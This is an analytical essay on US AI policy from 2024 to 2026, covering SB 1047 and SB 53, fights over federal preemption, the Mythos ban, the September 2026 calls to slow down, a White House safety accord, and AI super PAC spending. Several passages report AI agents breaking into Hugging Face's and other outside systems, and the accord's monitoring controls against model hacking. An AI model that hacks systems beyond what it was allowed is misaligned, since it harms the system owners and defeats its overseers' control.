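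OpenAI, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, and OpenAI warned that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of the state. Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

Newsom's veto message does not mention China or accuse anyone of wanting to slow AI down. He objected that the bill covered only the largest models, which might give the public "a false sense of security", and that it ignored how people used them. He worried about "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement" and insisted that any rule be based on "empirical evidence and science", which put the burden of proof on the people who wanted one. But he also agreed that there was a problem to solve and that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

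Newsom then asked a group of academics to advise the state. The group's leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047. Their report recommended more transparency, and Wiener used it to write SB 53, the disclosure law that Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto.

Wiener wrote both bills. Newsom vetoed the first but signed the second, even though complaints that safety rules help China had grown much louder in between, after DeepSeek's success and Vance's speech in Paris. The most likely reason is that the second bill was less demanding, with no shutdown requirement and no mandatory audit. The "deceleration" label may still have had some effect earlier, if fear of another veto led Wiener to propose a weaker bill.

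### Two hearings in the Senate

Sam Altman's testimony to Congress shows how the discussion changed. In May 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee that the government should create an agency to license the most powerful models. In May 2025, at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing called "Winning the AI Race", he was asked about requiring government approval before a release and said it would be "disastrous".

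The race had become the subject of the hearing, and a proposal Altman had once made himself now sounded like a threat to the country. But by then Republicans had also taken control of the Senate, and OpenAI had much more revenue to lose from a licensing system. Altman's support for pacing in September 2026 suggests that events influence his views at least as much as the language used in Washington does.

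### The fight over state laws

The China argument has been most prominent in the campaign to preempt state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz tried to get a version of this provision through the Senate, but senators voted 99–1 on 1 July to remove it, according to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank.

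The opposition was less complete than that vote suggests. Cruz voted to remove the measure because it had clearly failed by then. But it failed even though his party controlled the Senate. Republican governors had objected to losing their powers, and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wanted to protect musicians and children.

Republican leaders tried again in November to override state AI laws, this time through the annual defense bill. Trump wrote that without a single federal standard "China will easily catch us", in a post quoted in Feedbagel's *Republicans Seek to Revive Federal AI Regulation Preemption in Defense Bill*. But the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, warned that the measure might make many state laws protecting children unenforceable. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise dropped the effort in early December. According to Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows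 the AI industry is fighting a losing battle*, both attempts caused an uproar because they would have removed state rules without replacing them with a meaningful federal standard.

Trump then acted without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 described "a race with adversaries for supremacy" in AI. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money. It also called for a draft law that would override state rules but spare those on child safety, a concession to the conservatives who had objected.

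An executive order can't repeal a state law, and states kept passing AI laws. New York's governor signed the first version of the RAISE Act that same month, and Illinois enacted its audit requirement in July 2026. Pressure from Washington may have worked better on individual legislators. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that the White House urged Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill. Fiefia criticised the industry's political spending when he ran for the state Senate, and he won.

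Supporters of preemption offered no federal safety rules in exchange in 2025, but both of the 2026 drafts included some:

| Date | Proposal | Effect on state laws | Federal duties in exchange | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Budget bill | A ban on enforcement, ten years in the House version | None | Senators removed it, 99–1 |
| December 2025 | Defense bill | Federal override | None | Republican leaders dropped it |
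| June 2026 | House draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan | Three-year freeze on laws about AI development | Audits twice a year | Still a draft |
| September 2026 | Senate draft | Federal override | A duty of care, and government power to block unsafe models | Still a draft |

The 269-page June draft had sponsors from both parties, but House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The September draft went much further. A duty of care would oblige companies to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, and Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes the power to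 block unsafe models as part of the same negotiation.

Senators who wanted to override state laws ended up discussing a power to block models, which is close to what Sacks means by "an FDA for AI". This is strong evidence that warnings about China could not win preemption by themselves. But Congress still had not passed a broad law on frontier models by early December 2026, which benefits companies that want no federal rules.

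### Mythos and the power to stop a release

The Trump administration's treatment of Anthropic's Mythos models is the clearest case of officials slowing AI despite their dislike of deceleration. Two months after Anthropic disclosed how good Mythos Preview was at hacking, Trump set up a voluntary government review of new models. His administration also banned Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for a couple of weeks over worries about their cybersecurity safeguards.

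The ban delayed an American company by more time than anyone has yet been able to attribute to SB 53. It also reversed the burden of proof. Newsom had wanted evidence of danger before he would accept a rule, but a company whose model is banned has to satisfy officials before it can sell the model again.

One explanation is that hacking ability is easy for officials to understand. They already treat it as a matter for the security agencies, and they don't need a theory about superintelligence to be alarmed by a model that finds flaws in banks' software. The legal tool also mattered, because export-control law exists to keep dangerous technology away from adversaries. By using it, the administration could restrict the models and still believe it was protecting the American lead. The White House would probably have objected to a state law that required the same two-week wait in the name of safety.

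A less flattering explanation is that officials may have found it easier to ban Anthropic's models because they disliked the company, which Sacks had accused of "fear-mongering". If so, the hostility behind the label led to a restriction on AI instead of preventing one. The two explanations will be hard to tell apart until a company on better terms with the White House releases an equally dangerous model.

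### September 2026

The calls to slow down came after a rapid series of events. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, Mok and NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) together give most of the sequence:

- **3 September.** OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems not long before.
- **6 September.** OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer".
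- **8 September.** Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, agreed with him in public that AI could kill everyone and put the chance at more than 10 percent within a decade. On the same day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."
- **12 September.** Amodei published his essay on pacing at 10 a.m. in Washington. Musk endorsed it about an hour later, Altman at 12:30 and Demis Hassabis at 7 p.m.
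- **13 September.** Trump and Sacks rejected the executives' appeal. Speaker Mike Johnson said that if Congress rushed into an emergency session to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China".
- **14 September.** Trump called the dangers of AI a "hoax".
- **29 September.** Trump and six companies signed an accord on AI safety.

Bessent ruled out a pause four days before Amodei published his essay, so the administration's refusal can't have depended on the details of Amodei's plan, which rejected a pause and kept export controls on China. Bessent also said that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters". Someone who believes that will not accept any evidence of other dangers as a reason for delay, because they consider those dangers less important.

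The rejection is also the best evidence that the label can outweigh expertise. In 2023 a critic could say that the people asking for a pause were academics and campaigners who didn't build frontier models, but in 2026 the warnings came from the chief scientist of OpenAI and the heads of its main competitors. Trump still attributed them to "negative forces". He had other reasons to refuse, though, including a stock market that depended heavily on AI spending, and might have done so even without the label.

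### The White House accord

Sixteen days after rejecting the slowdown, Trump gathered the companies' leaders at the White House to sign the Accord on Super Intelligence, the name he now wants the government to use for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, the company's president Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of checks that they accepted for frontier models:

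1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and are meant to prevent models from hacking other systems.
2. A separate team inside the company checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

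The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no legal duties, but it acknowledges that putting the measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

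Much of the accord resembles what safety advocates had requested for years. SB 1047 included outside audits, and Illinois had made them compulsory two months earlier. But the accord does not limit how fast a company trains or releases a model, which was the point of Amodei's essay. The administration accepted the parts of the safety agenda that it could present as good management and left out limits on speed, the only part that was actually deceleration.

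It also left the checking to the companies. The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee might have caught the problem, but the executives might have dismissed its warnings too. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, had complained earlier in the month that OpenAI was trying to weaken or defeat mandatory audits in states such as Massachusetts. A company can consistently support audits it controls while opposing those it doesn't, so it matters a great deal here whether audits are required by law or only promised voluntarily.

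Being called a doomer evidently doesn't stop someone who controls a frontier model from being treated as an expert. Basu calls Amodei a "MAGA bogeyman", yet he was included because he runs one of the most important companies. The label may be a much greater obstacle for academics and campaigners, none of whom were among the six signatories.

### The money in the 2026 elections

Both sides of the argument spent heavily on the 2026 elections through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on a campaign as long as they don't coordinate with the candidate.

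Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and federal preemption, launched in August 2025. Its largest donors include Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and Greg Brockman and his wife Anna (Stan, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, 2026). By August 2026 it was a $140 million network (Arizona Capitol Times, 2026). Its stated mission is to oppose policies that, among other things, "enable China to gain global AI superiority" (Michigan Public, *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, 2026).

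Nathan Leamer, who heads the network's advocacy arm, thinks existing laws on fraud and product liability are enough. He would let companies move fast and deal with problems in court later, according to BusinessGhana's *The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown*. People whom an AI system has already harmed would then have to prove their case.

Public First, the main network on the other side, supports stronger safeguards. Its nonprofit arm said it had raised $80 million by the end of June, including $20 million from Anthropic (Axios, 2026, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that its money could not go to elections, but that Amodei personally gave the network $1 million.

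Public First, which supports AI regulation, has also adapted to the politics of the race with China, evidently by presenting regulation as patriotic. It ran advertisements for Senator Blackburn's TRUMP America AI Act, which would put the president's national framework into law, and for Senator Pete Ricketts, who wants tighter controls on chip exports. Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026) describes both campaigns.

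The largest fight was over Bores, who ran in the June Democratic primary for a safe seat in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He finished second to Micah Lasher, who had co-sponsored the same AI law but, WYSU (2026) notes, didn't attract the same attacks. Because both candidates supported the law, the result is weak evidence of whether voters object to AI safety laws.

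Each side claimed some gain. Brad Carson, a former congressman who helps lead Public First, said the race had made AI safety a prominent issue. Adam Kovacevich, who heads an industry group, replied that "you only need to spin when you don't succeed", in an article on the website of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group.

By late June, groups favouring faster innovation had spent $22 million and groups favouring safety had spent nearly $28 million, according to a count in Fortune (2026). Both sides became much more cautious after that. Just before the November election, Sledge found that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

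Leading the Future spent more on the South Carolina Senate election, where it backed the Republican Darline Graham, than on any other close race. Estimates of the amount range from $4.1 million (White 2026, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*) to $4.8 million (Stan). Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won.

Public First's record was mixed. It spent $600,000 against a Republican congressman in Colorado, who lost, but also $960,000 to support an Alabama Republican in a primary, who then lost in November. Democrats won control of Congress, so Republicans backed by either network tended to lose. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, thinks voters' anger about data centers contributed to the Democratic victories. That helped some supporters of AI regulation, but voters who are angry about their electricity bills don't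 necessarily have an opinion about superintelligence.

Super PACs' win rates are a poor guide to their influence. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, explains how the cryptocurrency industry's super PACs inflated theirs by giving small amounts to candidates who were certain to win. She thinks much of their leverage in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of them. If a senator abandons an AI bill because a super PAC might spend $10 million against them in the next primary, the super PAC has influenced policy without spending that money, and campaign finance records won't show it. That fear is probably weaker after November's midterms. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

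### Who promoted the backlash

Criticism of safety advocates rose sharply after Coxon's resignation. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 tweets and identify dozens of accounts that promoted the criticism. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", and criticising METR. All nine existed before 8 September but spiked after it.

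The accounts included those of Leading the Future, Andreessen Horowitz and the White House, which reposted a Pentagon account's statement that America wanted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Johnston concludes that people linked to the industry produced and amplified much of the campaign.

Johnston's evidence shows convincingly that industry groups took part in the backlash, but it is weaker on how much of it they caused. He selected accounts because they were promoting the criticism, so his sample can't show what share of all critics those accounts represented. Many people reacting independently to a resignation post with more than 170 million views would also produce a sudden spike. Johnston found heavy posting by commentators with no known ties to the industry, and by a few on the left who dismiss safety fears as corporate hype. To show coordination, he would need evidence of instructions,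 payments or shared drafts.

Johnston is a party to the dispute because he founded the Midas Project, a watchdog group that often criticises AI companies. His opponents make the reverse charge, that rich donors fund the warnings about AI. Open Philanthropy and Anthropic are the obvious examples. Johnston accepts that well-funded groups promote those warnings and deserve scepticism too.

Neither side is fully open about its money. Public First Action doesn't have to report its donors, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). According to Citation Needed, Build American AI, an affiliate of Leading the Future, doesn't have to either, although it presents its campaigns as broad public support for the industry. Leading the Future also routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, a practice that a watchdog alleges breaks federal disclosure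 rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Funding is a good reason to check what an advocate says, but money is an unlikely explanation for Coxon's warning, because he gave up a job at a company about to go public.

### Opinion polls and the China argument

In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group concerned with technological competition against China, 80 percent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9 percent preferred faster development with fewer rules. But the question did not mention China, and some respondents might have answered differently if it had.

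An older experiment tested arguments about China directly. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2018 for their report *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*. They told everyone that an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning, then randomly assigned some of them to read one of three short articles. One argued that the country should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, another warned that the race could lead to a catastrophic war, and the third appealed to common humanity.

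The article about staying ahead barely changed people's opinions. The warning about war reduced support for more US investment in military AI. Many people also saw no conflict between competing with China and cooperating with it.

That is mild evidence against the idea that the public drops its concerns as soon as a politician mentions China. However, the survey came years before ChatGPT, and its questions were about military spending and cooperation, not domestic safety rules. Even the comparison group had read about the arms race, so the experiment tested the effect of adding an argument to the idea of a race, not the effect of introducing that idea.

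A better experiment would describe one safety rule, such as a mandatory audit, to four random groups. One group would read only the description. Another would also read that China might catch up, another that critics call the rule's supporters decelerationists, and the last group would read both. The effect of mentioning China is then:

effect of mentioning China = support among those who read about China − support among those who did not

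With 1,000 people in each group, a comparison of any two groups would have a margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points, so it could detect a large drop in support but might miss a small one. The four groups would also show whether the insult affects support beyond the effect of the China argument, which ordinary polls can't show.

Public attention matters as well as public opinion. Johnston cites Blue Rose Research polling that suggests AI's importance to the public rose more in one week of September 2026 than in the previous year. The people attacking "doomers" that month failed to keep the subject quiet and may have drawn more attention to it.

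### Separating the label from lobbying, party and events

The people who use the label often also pay for the lobbying. Andreessen called deceleration an enemy in his manifesto and then helped to fund Leading the Future. When a legislator drops a bill after hearing the movement's arguments and facing its political spending, nobody outside the office can tell which had more influence. Leading the Future did not exist when Cruz promoted the moratorium in 2025, so its money can't explain that attempt, but AI companies already employed many lobbyists who could have influenced it.

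Party loyalty has been weaker than the White House's position suggests. Republican senators voted down the moratorium, Fiefia defied Trump in Utah, and Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed the strongest state bill. Party loyalty probably matters more inside the administration, where the president can fire officials, than among governors and legislators, who answer to their own voters.

Real incidents had the most visible effect. Mythos led to government intervention within months, and after several models hacked other people's systems, the companies signed a promise to prevent it. But incidents alone don't determine the response. The Hugging Face break-in persuaded Amodei to ask for a speed limit, while the White House response was a voluntary audit. Ideology, money and fear of China could each explain that difference, and public records can't show how much each contributed.

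The label's largest effect may have been to keep legislators from introducing bills they would otherwise have written, which would also be the hardest effect to find. Researchers could look for evidence in early drafts and legislative staff's correspondence, which might show that a requirement was dropped because of how it would sound. They could also describe the same rule to staff in two ways, as a safety measure and as protection against Chinese theft, and see which version staff recommend.

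Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the midterms to leave the patchwork of state laws in place but thinks they could lead to a federal standard. Democrats in the new Congress could start with a bill that only makes the accord's outside audits compulsory. Trump has already endorsed the audits and the companies have promised to carry them out, so the bill would add little delay if they are keeping their word. If Trump vetoed it on the grounds that it would slow the country down, the time an audit takes would not easily explain his objection.
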